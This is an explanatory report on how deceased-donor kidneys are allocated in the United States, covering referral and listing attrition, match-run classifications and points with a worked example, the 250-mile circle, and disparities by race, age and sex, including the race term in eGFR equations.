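# Deceased-donor kidney allocation in the United States: the algorithms, the acceptance predictors, and disparities by race, age and sex

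## How a deceased donor's kidney reaches a patient

Deceased-donor kidney allocation determines which patient receives a kidney from someone who has died. In the United States, a national computer system ranks waiting patients anew for each donor, and the hospitals treating them accept or refuse each offer. Kidneys are scarce. Most people whose kidneys have failed need dialysis, which filters the blood artificially, unless they get a transplant, and suitable patients usually live longer with a transplant. Researchers have found differences by race, age and sex in who gets a kidney and how soon. The formulas are an obvious possible cause because they do much of the sorting, but how much of the difference they could cause depends on the stage at which patients miss out on a transplant.

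About 831,000 Americans live with kidney failure and 557,869 of them are on dialysis, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026). On April 3, 2026 the kidney waiting list held 97,059 people. Hospitals performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, 21,052 of them with kidneys from deceased donors and the rest from living ones. Those counts appear in UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*, a release from the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit contractor that runs the matching computer. (The American Kidney Fund puts the deceased-donor figure 804 higher, perhaps because it includes people who received a kidney and a pancreas together.)

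The number of deceased donors fell by 2.5% in 2025, to 16,550, the first drop in more than a decade. Thousands of people had taken their names off donor registries after reports that organ removal had gone ahead while some donors still showed signs of life, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). The timing is consistent with a link, but UNOS said only that the decrease "needs to be better understood."

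### The institutions and their overhaul

Congress created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) in 1984 to keep a national waiting list and match organs to patients. The OPTN sets allocation policy, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees the network. *Organ Transplantation* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 55 organ procurement organizations (OPOs) and 252 transplant hospitals among the OPTN's members. An OPO finds potential donors, asks families for consent, recovers the organs and makes the offers. Each OPO has an exclusive territory, and Medicare requires every hospital there to work with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) blames this monopoly for poor performance.

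The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) analyzes national transplant data, rates programs and publishes tools that help patients compare centers, but it does not place organs. The choice of center matters because how quickly a patient gets a transplant varies roughly 16-fold between centers, according to Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026).

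UNOS won the first contract to run the OPTN in 1986 and had no competitor for almost four decades. The same people sat on the boards of both organizations until Congress changed the law in 2023. By then, HRSA had announced that it would split the work among several contractors and build a new matching system, after years of complaints about unequal access, unused organs and unreliable data. An independent, elected OPTN board took office in 2025, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). Also in 2025, HRSA told the OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution, a proposal to replace the current ranked categories with a single score, until it had dealt with organs being given to patients out of list order.

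Under a contract extension that began on December 30, 2025, UNOS kept the matching software and the data but lost responsibility for patient safety, compliance and support for the policy committees (UNOS, 2026). In May 2026, HRSA gave safety and compliance to General Dynamics Information Technology, in partnership with Arbor Research, according to HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026). HRSA (2026) announced the award of the committee-support contract on July 27. UNOS's extension ends no later than December 29, 2026, and as of early December no one had publicly announced who would run the matching software afterwards. GAO had warned in January that the health department lacked detailed plans for the next phase of the overhaul, and the department agreed with GAO's recommendations.

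Pressure on the OPOs has also grown. HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) reports that the government is moving to decertify Network for Hope, which serves Kentucky and parts of three other states, after reviews found safety failures that a year of oversight did not correct. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has let a federal rule for removing underperforming OPOs go ahead. Kidneys are still allocated under OPTN policy, using UNOS software.

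### From kidney failure to the waiting list

A patient must be on the waiting list to receive a kidney offer, and no national formula determines who gets on it. A kidney specialist or other doctor refers the patient to a transplant center. The center runs blood tests, scans and a mental health assessment, reviews the medical history, and applies its own criteria. If it accepts the patient, it registers them as a candidate. Another center may accept someone the first one turned down.

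Until recently, nobody had a national view of this stage because OPTN records begin at listing. Allan Massie of NYU Langone called everything before listing a "black box" in HCPLive's *Why Fewer Than Half of Referred Patients Reach Kidney Transplant Evaluation* (2026). Massie and his co-authors used Epic Cosmos, a pool of electronic health records from 1,850 hospitals that covers more than a third of American transplant centers, to trace 720,348 adults whom doctors had referred for a kidney transplant between 2014 and 2025. *Evaluating Barriers to Kidney Transplantation in the United States* (Donnelly, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) reports that 48% of these patients began an evaluation, 19% reached the waiting list and 10% received a transplant.

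Of every 100 people referred, 52 never started evaluation, 29 started it but did not get onto the list, and 9 got onto the list but had not received a transplant by the end of the data. Some coverage mistook the share who started evaluation for the share who didn't, and reported that nearly half never started. Some of the later referrals were no doubt still in progress, but patients who advanced typically started evaluation two months after referral and joined the list four months after that, so unfinished cases can hardly account for most of the loss. "Our study shows that this is not getting better," Conor Donnelly, the lead author, told HCPLive (2026).

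In a regression comparing otherwise similar people, those with severe obesity were 30% less likely to begin an evaluation. Many centers treat obesity as a medical reason to decline a patient, but about a fifth of candidates on the 2024 list had a body mass index of 35 or more. The other effects in the paper's summary are much smaller. People who had never married were 6% less likely to begin an evaluation, and those in rural areas were 2% less likely, though the margin of error for the rural estimate reaches zero. HCPLive also reports that progress was especially unlikely for older patients, poorer patients, those whose first language was Spanish, and patients at small centers or programs in the South.

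According to ConsultantLive's *Can transplant center referral impact kidney transplant evaluation*, nobody can establish whether these people were fit for a transplant until their evaluation is complete. That overstates the case a little, because centers did turn some patients away beforehand as unsuitable. But where centers recorded why a patient never reached evaluation, unsuitability made up only 18% of the reasons. Another 13% were the patient's own decision, 12% were failures to make contact, 7% were money or insurance trouble, and 4% were deaths. Failures to make contact are much easier to prevent than medical refusals.

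The clearest evidence on race comes from an earlier study, described by Vanderbilt Health, in which Caroline Godfrey and colleagues split the process into three steps. They found that Black patients were less likely than others to get from referral to evaluation. They found no racial gap between evaluation and listing, but there was one again between listing and transplant. *Access to transplant for African American and Latino patients* (McKinney, 2025) reports that language and cultural barriers make Latino patients less likely to complete the evaluation.

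The evidence on sex is weaker. Men made up 52% of the referred patients in the NYU study but 62.1% of the national list in 2024, which might mean that women drop out more often between referral and listing. But the same comparison would imply that White patients drop out more often than others (47% of referrals, 36.5% of the list), which is hard to reconcile with the Vanderbilt result. The two populations probably differ in other ways, so the comparison is only tentative evidence about women.

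The NYU and OPTN data both leave out patients whose doctors never referred them to a transplant center. According to the American Kidney Fund, Black Americans are 4.3 times as likely as White Americans to have kidney failure, so a waiting list on which Black patients look well represented may still be missing many who could benefit.

### From donor to operating room

When a patient has died or is close to death, the hospital works with its organ procurement organization (OPO). The OPO checks the patient's medical history for anything that would rule out donation, such as a current cancer, and seeks the family's consent. It then enters the donor's details, including blood type and the hospital's zip code, into the matching system.

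The software first removes candidates who could not use the kidney, for instance because of blood type, and then ranks the rest. This ranked list, called the match run, applies only to that donor's organ. Waiting time counts most for kidneys, and income, celebrity and insurance play no part, according to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022).

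The center with the top-ranked candidate generally has one hour to provisionally accept or refuse the kidney. If it refuses or does not respond, the offer moves to the next candidate's center, which has 30 minutes. A donated kidney keeps for 24 to 36 hours at most, and twenty refusals in a row, each taking the full time allowed, would use up ten and a half of them. Poor record-keeping wastes some of that time. The National Academies cite an estimate that, between 2008 and 2015, 14% to 20% of the kidneys that were eventually transplanted had first been offered to at least one candidate who was already dead.

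Centers often refuse kidneys, for reasons that vary by center, and some kidneys are never accepted. The non-use rate, the share of kidneys recovered for transplant but never transplanted, was 29.3% in 2024, according to the official yearly statistics by Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The rate was 68.9% for kidneys from donors aged 65 or older. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the overall rate fell in 2025, but so did the number of deceased-donor transplants.

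Lentine and colleagues followed the adults who joined the waiting list between 2019 and 2021. After three years, 32.4% had received a deceased donor's kidney, 12.9% had received a living donor's, 28.2% were still waiting, 6.7% had died and 19.8% had left the list for other reasons. At any given time, a large share of candidates are temporarily inactive, meaning that they stay registered but cannot receive offers. In 2024, 42% were inactive.

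The racial pattern after patients join the waiting list is very different from the one before. Black candidates received deceased-donor kidneys at the highest rate of any racial group in 2024, 26.5 transplants for every 100 years of candidates' combined waiting time. Lentine and colleagues attribute this to a 2023 policy that restored waiting time Black candidates had lost under an older equation for estimating kidney function. Candidates aged 65 and over had the highest rate of any adult age group, at 24.6, compared with 20.9 for those aged 50 to 64. Women had a slightly higher rate than men.

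These rates don't prove that the whole process favors Black or older patients, because they count time only from listing, whereas the match run also credits earlier years on dialysis. Someone who joins the list after a long time on dialysis starts near the top and may get a kidney quickly. That transplant raises the group's rate, which doesn't account for the years of delay before listing.

Black patients receive a much smaller share of living donors' kidneys than of deceased donors' kidneys. They made up 30.5% of the adult waiting list at the end of 2024 and 36.4% of that year's deceased-donor recipients, but only 13.0% of living-donor recipients. White patients made up 35.1% of the list and 59.9% of living-donor recipients. A living donor usually chooses the recipient, so the national ranking contributes little to this gap.

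### Which algorithms bind and which advise

Three kinds of algorithm operate along this path, and they differ in how much anyone has to obey them.

Four numbers used in kidney allocation are each calculated from a few measurements with a fixed formula. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) indicates kidney function from a blood test, and for a patient not yet on dialysis it determines when waiting time can begin. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) grades the donor's kidney by its expected risk of failure, and Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) grades the candidate by expected survival. Calculated panel reactive antibody (cPRA) is the percentage of donors whose organs the candidate's antibodies would attack. Some of these formulas came from statistical studies. OPTN policy prescribes how each result is used in the ranking, so changing one term in a formula can move thousands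 of people up or down.

The ranking rules combine those numbers with waiting time, distance and other factors to set the order of the match run. The OPO must make its offers in that order, though OPOs sometimes bypass it. The OPTN can put a member that breaks the rules on probation or ask the health secretary to end its participation in Medicare, and HRSA now compiles allocation compliance reports on all 55 OPOs. Centers are free to decline offers, so a candidate who is first on the match run may not get the kidney because a surgeon has declined it on the candidate's behalf.

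Statistical predictors, some built with machine learning, estimate whether a center will accept a kidney, whether the kidney will go unused, and how long a candidate might wait for a better one. They inform the people making the decision but do not affect how candidates are ranked. They can still cause harm, because a surgeon or coordinator who trusts a forecast may treat it much like a rule.

*Developing and Validating Machine Learning-Driven Risk Indices to Predict Patient Dropout* describes similar predictors for the stage before listing, built on records from Houston Methodist Hospital. Its referral model used data from 8,966 patients referred between 2016 and 2023 to estimate who would fail to attend a first evaluation visit within six months. A center could use such a score to decide which patients to call again. But the study excluded patients the hospital could not contact and those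 whose insurance it did not take. In the NYU study, these two problems made up about a fifth of the recorded reasons for never reaching evaluation, so the model's training data probably omitted many of the patients who dropped out.

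## How the national system ranks candidates for each kidney

A match run ranks candidates in two stages. The software first assigns every compatible candidate to a numbered group, called a classification, and everyone in classification 1 comes before everyone in classification 2. It then ranks the candidates within each classification by points. A candidate with a very high score can therefore rank below someone with a low score in an earlier classification.

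This structure dates from December 2014, when the OPTN introduced the kidney allocation system. The OPTN's proposal aimed to lengthen survival after transplant, reduce the number of unused kidneys, and improve access for candidates whose biology makes them hard to match. The current rules are in the version of Policy 8 that took effect on October 31, 2024 (OPTN, 2024). The amendment log in the OPTN's *Policies* (2025) shows no further change to Policy 8 up to November 13, 2025. None of the approved changes still awaiting implementation in August 2026 concerned kidney ranking, according to the OPTN's *Notices of Approved Actions* (2026), and neither did the two policies that the OPTN board approved that November.

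### Screening and the four quality bands

Screening starts with blood type. Type O kidneys go to type O candidates, type B to type B, and type AB to type AB, while type A kidneys can go to type A or AB candidates. Patients with other blood types could also receive type O kidneys, but the rule reserves these for type O patients, who make up about half the list and can normally receive only type O kidneys. The OPTN relaxes the rule for type O and type B kidneys when the tissue match is perfect.

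Antibodies also rule out some candidates. Human cells carry proteins called human leukocyte antigens (HLA), which differ from person to person, and some candidates have antibodies that would attack particular HLA types. A candidate's transplant center lists those types as unacceptable, and the software leaves the candidate off the match run for any donor who has one of them. The same list determines the candidate's cPRA.

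Some kidneys never reach the ordinary ranking because an OPO that recovers a kidney along with other organs must first offer the kidney, under separate rules, to people who need two organs, such as a heart and a kidney. The OPTN's *Establish Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) proposed a common order of priority for these cases, but it was not among the approved changes awaiting implementation in August 2026.

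For the remaining kidneys, the KDPI determines which of four lists of classifications applies. All four rank candidates with a cPRA of 100% first, since these candidates are compatible with hardly any donors. The lists differ mainly in the priority they give to children, previous living donors and people with a long expected survival.

| KDPI | Classifications | Distinctive rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 43 | Previous living donors and children near the top; adults with the longest expected survival ahead of most others |
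| 21–34 | 32 | Previous living donors and children near the top; expected survival plays no part |
| 35–85 | 32 | Previous living donors near the top; no general priority for children |
| 86–100 | 25 | Adults only, except for perfect tissue matches; no priority for previous living donors |

In the two years from March 2021, 20% of donors were in the best band, 14% in the next, 51% in the third (35–85) and 15% in the last, according to the OPTN's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation* (2023).

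### The order of the classifications

The list for the best kidneys is the longest. Its first four classifications are for candidates with a cPRA of 100%, first those whose hospital is within 250 nautical miles (about 288 ordinary miles) of the donor's, then those elsewhere in the country. The next three groups, all within the 250-mile circle, are people who once donated an organ, candidates who joined the list before turning 18, and medically urgent candidates. To qualify as urgent, a patient must have no usable sites left for dialysis in both arms, both legs and the abdomen. Candidates with a cPRA of 99% and then 98% follow, also only within the circle.

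Classifications 12 to 26 are for perfect tissue matches, in which the donor has no mismatched antigen at the HLA sites A, B and DR. Adults outside the circle qualify for these classifications only if they have a cPRA of at least 21% and, for these best kidneys, are in the top 20% of expected survival, as measured by EPTS. Other adults in that top 20% come next if they are within the circle. Most remaining adults in the circle are in classification 39, after which the kidney is offered to the rest of the country.

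For a kidney in the 35–85 band, most adults within the circle are in classification 28, which covers "all remaining candidates". Candidates whose kidneys failed after a liver, heart or lung transplant rank just ahead of them. To qualify, these patients must have joined the kidney list within a year of that transplant and needed dialysis or had very low kidney function between 60 and 365 days after it.

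### Points within a classification

Candidates earn 1/365 of a point for each day they wait, or one point a year, so the points for every other item in the formula can be read as years of waiting.

| Factor | Points | KDPI range |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 per year | All |
| cPRA of 20% or more | 0.08 to 202.10 | 0–85 |
| No mismatch at HLA-DR | 2 | 0–85 |
| One mismatch at HLA-DR | 1 | 0–85 |
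| Perfect tissue match, aged 0–10 | 4 | 0–85 |
| Perfect tissue match, aged 11–17 | 3 | 0–85 |
| Aged 0–10 | 1 | 0–34 |
| Previous living donor | 4 | 0–85 |
| Hospital within 250 nautical miles | 2, falling to 0 at the edge | All |
| Hospital 250 to 2,500 nautical miles away | 4, falling to 0 at the limit | All |

The cPRA points rise slowly at first and then very steeply. A cPRA of 20–29% is worth 0.08 points, or about a month of waiting, and 50–59% is worth 0.48. The award reaches 2.46 at 80–84%, 6.71 at 90–94%, 24.40 at 98%, 50.09 at 99% and 202.10 at 100%. This shape makes sense because kidneys come up often for someone near the top of the list. A candidate who can take half of them waits only a little longer than one who can take them all, but one who can take only one in a hundred could wait years at the top without a compatible offer.

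Distance points decrease linearly with distance, both inside and outside the circle. For a hospital *d* nautical miles from the donor hospital, they equal 2 − 2*d*/250 inside the circle and 4 − 4(*d* − 250)/2,250 outside it. Candidates just outside the circle get more distance points than anyone inside, but this doesn't move them ahead, because the two groups are in different classifications and the extra points only affect the order within the outside group.

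Candidates with equal points are ranked by registration date. Medical urgency comes before points in the earliest classifications, up to and including those for candidates with a cPRA of 100%, previous living donors, children and medically urgent candidates.

### A worked match run

Suppose a donor has blood type A and a KDPI of 50, and three candidates also have type A blood. None has antibodies against this donor, and none is a perfect match.

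Paul began dialysis seven years ago but joined the list only three years ago. His hospital is 50 nautical miles away, and he has one HLA-DR mismatch. Grace has been on dialysis for two years and has a cPRA of 92% after several pregnancies. Her hospital is 200 nautical miles away, and she has two HLA-DR mismatches. Ray has been on dialysis for ten years and has no HLA-DR mismatches, but his hospital is 475 nautical miles away.

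| | Paul | Grace | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 7.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| cPRA | 0.00 | 6.71 | 0.00 |
| HLA-DR match | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Distance | 1.60 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| **Total points** | **9.60** | **9.11** | **15.60** |
| Classification | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Ray has by far the most points but comes last because he is in classification 30, which is for candidates outside the circle. Paul narrowly beats Grace, but only because his waiting time runs from the start of dialysis. If it ran from the day he joined the list, he would have 5.60 points in total and Grace would come first.

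Small changes to the case would also reverse the order. With a cPRA of 98%, Grace would move up to classification 10 and rank ahead of Paul however long he had waited. For a kidney with a KDPI of 15, she would also come first if her expected survival were in the top 20% and his were not. For a kidney with a KDPI of 90, only waiting time and distance would count, and Paul would lead by 8.60 points to 2.40.

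### Tissue matching and blood type

The ranking does not use race or sex, but the traits it does use are more common in some groups than in others. The OPTN has changed several rules for that reason.

HLA types vary with ancestry, so a candidate is more likely to match a donor of the same background. White candidates benefited when the formula gave matching heavy weight. The system stopped giving points for matching at the HLA-B site in 2003. According to *United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) Database Analysis*, studies after this and later reforms found that the racial gap had narrowed but not closed.

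The reform kept some advantage for HLA matching. A candidate can still gain two points for matching at HLA-DR, equivalent to two years of waiting. HLA-B still counts towards a perfect match, and perfectly matched candidates have their own classifications ahead of most adults. White candidates probably still benefit from both provisions. Perfectly matched kidneys tend to last longer, so removing the priority for perfect matches would do some medical harm.

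Candidates with blood type B have the lowest transplant rates, according to Teija Madhusoodanan, Warren McKinney and colleagues, who report that about 21% of African American candidates have type B, compared with 11% of White and 10% of Latino candidates. Since 2014, the national rules have let type B candidates receive kidneys from donors with certain weaker forms of type A, known as A2 and A2B. The rules place type B candidates for these kidneys in a classification just ahead of the comparable general one.

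The national rules allow type B candidates to receive these kidneys only if their center has a written policy on how high a candidate's antibodies against type A blood may be, gets the candidate's written consent, and confirms eligibility about every 90 days. McKinney and colleagues suggest that centers adopt such a policy if their Black type B candidates are getting fewer transplants.

### Waiting time from the start of dialysis

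Before December 2014, waiting time generally began when a patient joined the list, so patients referred late lost years of credit. Waiting time now starts when the patient begins regular dialysis, even if they join the list much later. An adult who is not on dialysis starts to earn time after listing, once kidney function falls to a set threshold. Candidates who join before turning 18 earn time from registration, whatever their kidney function.

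This backdating mattered most to groups that reach the list late, because it gives candidates credit for the years they spent on dialysis before joining. In the data that McKinney and colleagues analyzed, about 16% of African American candidates and 14% of Latino candidates had spent four years or more on dialysis when they joined, compared with 6% of White candidates.

Crediting patients for time on dialysis before they joined the list cannot give them the chance to avoid dialysis. Patients who join before starting dialysis can begin earning points while their own kidneys still work, and some receive a transplant before they ever need dialysis. About 45% of White candidates had joined this early, compared with 24% of African American and 22% of Latino candidates. Black and Hispanic candidates remained less likely to get one of these early transplants after 2014, and the gap grew slightly,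 according to *Structural Barriers Underlying Kidney and Liver Transplant Inequity in Hispanic Americans*.

Backdating also does not help patients who never join the waitlist. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* followed 439,455 Black and White adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019. In total, 20.5% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients joined the list, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, Black patients were 14% less likely to join.

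Early assessments of the 2014 system differed. Two years after it began, Mark Aeder, a former chair of the OPTN's kidney committee, said in a UNOS announcement that the imbalance affecting African American and Hispanic candidates "has now disappeared." He compared each group's share of transplants with its share of the waiting list. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that short-term studies found higher transplant rates for Black patients and other minorities. But *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum* cites early evidence that the reforms had not significantly reduced disparities.

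Both assessments can be right. Many Black and Hispanic candidates had spent years on dialysis before 2014, and the new rule credited them with those years all at once. Their share of transplants would have risen quickly even if a newly listed Black candidate still fared worse than a White candidate with the same waiting time. Aeder's comparison also covers only people already on the list.

### Points for antibodies

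Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can all cause antibodies against HLA, because each exposes the body to someone else's tissue. Pregnancy makes women more likely than men to have a high cPRA. If the ranking gave no points for high cPRA, many of these women would wait longer for a kidney.

Under the OPTN (2013) rules, a candidate whose antibody level (cPRA) was 80% or higher got four points if a preliminary test showed no reaction to the donor. Someone who could accept one donor in five therefore got the same points as someone who could accept one in a hundred. The sliding scale that replaced this rule in 2014 gives far more points to the candidates who are hardest to match, but those with a cPRA of 80–84% now get 2.46, less than the earlier four.

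African American candidates should also benefit from the scale, since 18% of them had a cPRA of 80% or more in the data from McKinney and colleagues, compared with 13% of White and Latino candidates. However, McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Kulkarni and colleagues, which found that highly sensitized African American candidates were still less likely to get a transplant than White candidates with similar levels of sensitization.

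### The 250-mile circle

Until 2021, the national system offered most kidneys first to candidates in the donation service area, the territory of the OPO that recovered them. It then offered them to candidates in one of 11 larger regions, and finally to the whole country. These territories differed greatly in size and in the balance between donors and patients, so two similar candidates on either side of a boundary could have very different waits.

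On March 15, 2021, the OPTN replaced both kinds of boundary with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. For kidneys from Alaska, which has few transplant options nearby, the OPTN centers the circle on the Seattle-Tacoma airport. *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (OPTN, 2019) also moved previous living donors from classification 40 to 5 for the best kidneys, and children from 41 to 6. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* (Charnaya, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that children of every race waited longer after the 2014 system began.

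The OPTN compared the two years before the circle was introduced with the two years after. Its transplant rate is the number of deceased-donor transplants per 100 patient-years of active waiting.

| Group | Increase in transplant rate |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 29% |
| Black | 38% |
| Hispanic | 35% |
| Asian | 35% |
| Three or more years on dialysis at listing | 46% |
| cPRA of 80–97% | 81% |
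| Children aged 0–5 | 40% |
| Children aged 6–11 | 62% |
| Children aged 12–17 | 49% |

Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates all gained more than the average, so the rate for White candidates must have risen by less. The very large gain for sensitized candidates is expected with a wider circle, because they need a large pool of donors to find a compatible one and their extra points now apply to kidneys from more donors.

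The circle probably did not cause the whole increase. Transplants rose by about 13%, from 34,368 to 38,707, and the total time candidates spent actively waiting fell by about the same percentage, which together produced the 29% rise in the transplant rate. The number of kidney donors also grew by 19%, which a change in the order of the list would not explain. The first period included the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the OPTN warns that the policy's true effect may be very difficult to determine.

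Wider sharing also had drawbacks. The median distance between the donor's hospital and the recipient's rose from 71 to 120 nautical miles, and the median time kidneys spent on ice rose from 17.2 to 19.5 hours. The share of transplanted kidneys that were slow to start working rose from 29% to 33%, although survival after one year did not change. Non-use rose from 21% to 26%, perhaps partly because a larger share of donors had died after their heart stopped, and such kidneys score worse on KDPI. The number of transplants rose in 35 donation service areas and fell in 21.

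### Racial gaps after listing

The most detailed evidence on race since 2014 comes from McKinney and colleagues, who used SRTR data on 290,763 adults who were on the waiting list at some point between January 2015 and June 2023. Of these, 41% were White, 36% African American and 22% Latino. About 35% to 36% of each group had received a deceased donor's kidney by the end, but the median wait was 4.2 years for White candidates, 4.6 for African American candidates and 5.0 for Latino candidates.

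The study then calculated hazard ratios, which compare how fast two groups receive transplants over time. A ratio of 1 means the same rate as White non-Latino candidates, and 0.78 means a rate 22% lower.

| Comparison | African American | Latino |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Adjusted for candidates' characteristics | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Adjusted, before the circle | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Adjusted, after the circle | 0.88 | 0.79 |
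| Adjusted, whole period, plus OPTN region | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Adjusted, whole period, plus donation service area | 0.88 | 1.04 |

Adjustment made the racial gap much wider here, although it usually shrinks such gaps in health research. The most likely reason is that African American and Latino candidates get a head start from their longer time on dialysis before listing. The unadjusted figures include that head start, while the adjusted ones compare candidates with the same dialysis time at listing, blood type, cPRA, age, insurance and other characteristics. The unadjusted ratio is more useful to a candidate wondering how long the wait will be after listing. The adjusted ratio, which shows a substantial gap, is better for judging whether similar candidates have the same chance.

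Racial gaps in transplant rates narrowed after the circle began in March 2021. African American candidates received transplants at a rate 26% below that of similar White candidates before the change and about 12% below afterwards. For Latino candidates, the gap fell from 31% to 21%. These results fit the increases the OPTN measured, but both analyses use the same national records, so neither independently confirms the other. The later period also includes the first six months of the policy that restored lost waiting time to Black candidates, which would have helped to narrow their gap. Because the data begin in 2015, the study cannot measure the effect of the 2014 reform.

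Location appears to account for the gap in transplant rates between Latino and White candidates. After adjustment for donation service area, Latino candidates received transplants at a 4% higher rate than White candidates. About 40% of Latino candidates were in a single OPTN region, compared with 12% of White candidates. *Renal Disease and Kidney Transplantation in Hispanic American Persons* describes the same reversal in earlier research and notes that Hispanic patients tend to live in areas with longer waits. The 250-mile circle reduced these local differences but could not remove them, because candidates in crowded areas still compete mainly with others nearby.

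Location explains less of the gap for African American candidates. Adjusting for it reduces their gap from 22% to about 12%. Time spent inactive does not appear to explain the gap, because 30% of African American candidates had been inactive for a year or more, compared with 29% of White candidates, and counting only active time left the gap about the same size (the ratio is 0.76 in the paper's text and 0.78 in its table). Tissue matching may contribute, because the model did not include how well candidates matched the donors who became available. Centers' decisions could also contribute, because a center that declines more offers for its Black patients would lower their transplant rate without changing anyone's place on the match run.

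## The race term in kidney function equations and lost waiting time

A candidate who is not on dialysis cannot start accruing waiting time until their kidney function falls to 20 mL/min. For decades, laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that gave Black patients a higher result, so a White candidate could qualify for waiting time when a Black candidate with the same blood test result did not. The OPTN banned race-based equations in 2022, and since January 2023 it has required hospitals to recover the time that Black candidates lost.

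### How eGFR is calculated

Muscles produce a waste called creatinine, which healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Creatinine builds up as the kidneys fail, and equations convert its level into eGFR, an estimate of how many milliliters the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Muscular people make more creatinine, so two people with the same level can have different kidney function. The equations use age and sex to allow for this, and the older ones also used race.

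Doctors in the United States mostly used two equations, known as MDRD and CKD-EPI after the research projects that produced them. The race term raised eGFR for Black patients by 21% in MDRD and 16% in CKD-EPI, according to DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*. For a man near the threshold, the 2009 version of CKD-EPI is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if Black

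The 2021 version has no race term:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age)

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per deciliter.

| Equation | Result if not Black | Result if Black |
|---|---|---|
| MDRD | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, a White man with this result would start accruing waiting time the day he registered. A Black man would have to wait until his result without the race term fell to 17.3, or to 16.5 under MDRD. If he was losing two points of kidney function a year, that would delay him by about 16 months under CKD-EPI and 21 months under MDRD.

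For the 2021 equation, developers refitted the whole formula without race instead of only deleting the multiplier. This lowered the estimates for Black patients and slightly raised them for everyone else. The estimate for the White man in the example rises from 18.0 to 19.1, so patients like him start accruing waiting time slightly later.

Age and sex still affect the estimate. A 50-year-old woman with the same creatinine level would have an eGFR of about 14, and a 70-year-old man would have about 17. Women and older people have less muscle on average, so a given creatinine level usually means worse kidney function for them.

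The race term rested on a similar argument. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, studies in the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black participants and attributed them to greater muscle mass. David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told Durham (2025) in *Is the patient Black?* that many race-adjusted tools began as "a well-intentioned progressive effort" to serve Black patients better. He said their creators did not check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

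Even if the average difference between the study groups was real, it was a poor guide to any one patient's muscle mass. The calculators also offered only two options, "Black" and "Not Black," with none for people of mixed ancestry. UNOS itself called race "an unreliable proxy for genetic difference" in 2022.

Testing for cystatin C could in principle reduce the need for such proxies, because the level of this protein in the blood depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Some newer equations combine the two. However, when Elaine Ku and her colleagues compared the race-free equations, the combined one still left a racial difference in the waiting time patients could earn before dialysis, while the creatinine-only equation did not. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing 'Race Adjustment' May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) reports that Ku wanted other studies to confirm the result.

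### Why dialysis changes the effect

For patients who register after starting dialysis, waiting time counts from the date dialysis began, which does not depend on an equation. The race term therefore did not change the starting date for Black patients in this group.

Candidates directly lost waiting time if they registered before starting dialysis and the race term pushed their results above 20. Some could have avoided this loss because OPTN policy also accepted creatinine clearance or a direct measurement of kidney function, according to the federal court ruling in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025). But a doctor had to order the additional test.

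Patients already on dialysis could still have lost time indirectly. Doctors use eGFR to decide when to refer patients to a kidney specialist or a transplant center, so an inflated result could delay referral and then registration. Some patients who joined the list after years of dialysis might otherwise have joined before dialysis began. UNOS acknowledged in June 2022 that the race term "may have negatively affected the timing of transplant listing."

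*Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, found that Black patients had 54% lower odds than White patients of receiving a transplant before dialysis. This gap is consistent with Black patients losing waiting time because of the race term, but late referral and poorer insurance would produce the same pattern, so the race term probably accounts for only part of it.

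### The ban and the order to restore time

Some hospitals dropped the race term well before national bodies recommended doing so. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston was the first, in 2017, according to Durham. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, and in 2021 they recommended the race-free CKD-EPI equation.

In June 2022, the OPTN decided to require race-neutral calculations of kidney function, and the requirement took effect on July 27. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that it covered new registrations but did not help Black candidates already on the list. They kept the later starting dates that the old equations had given them.

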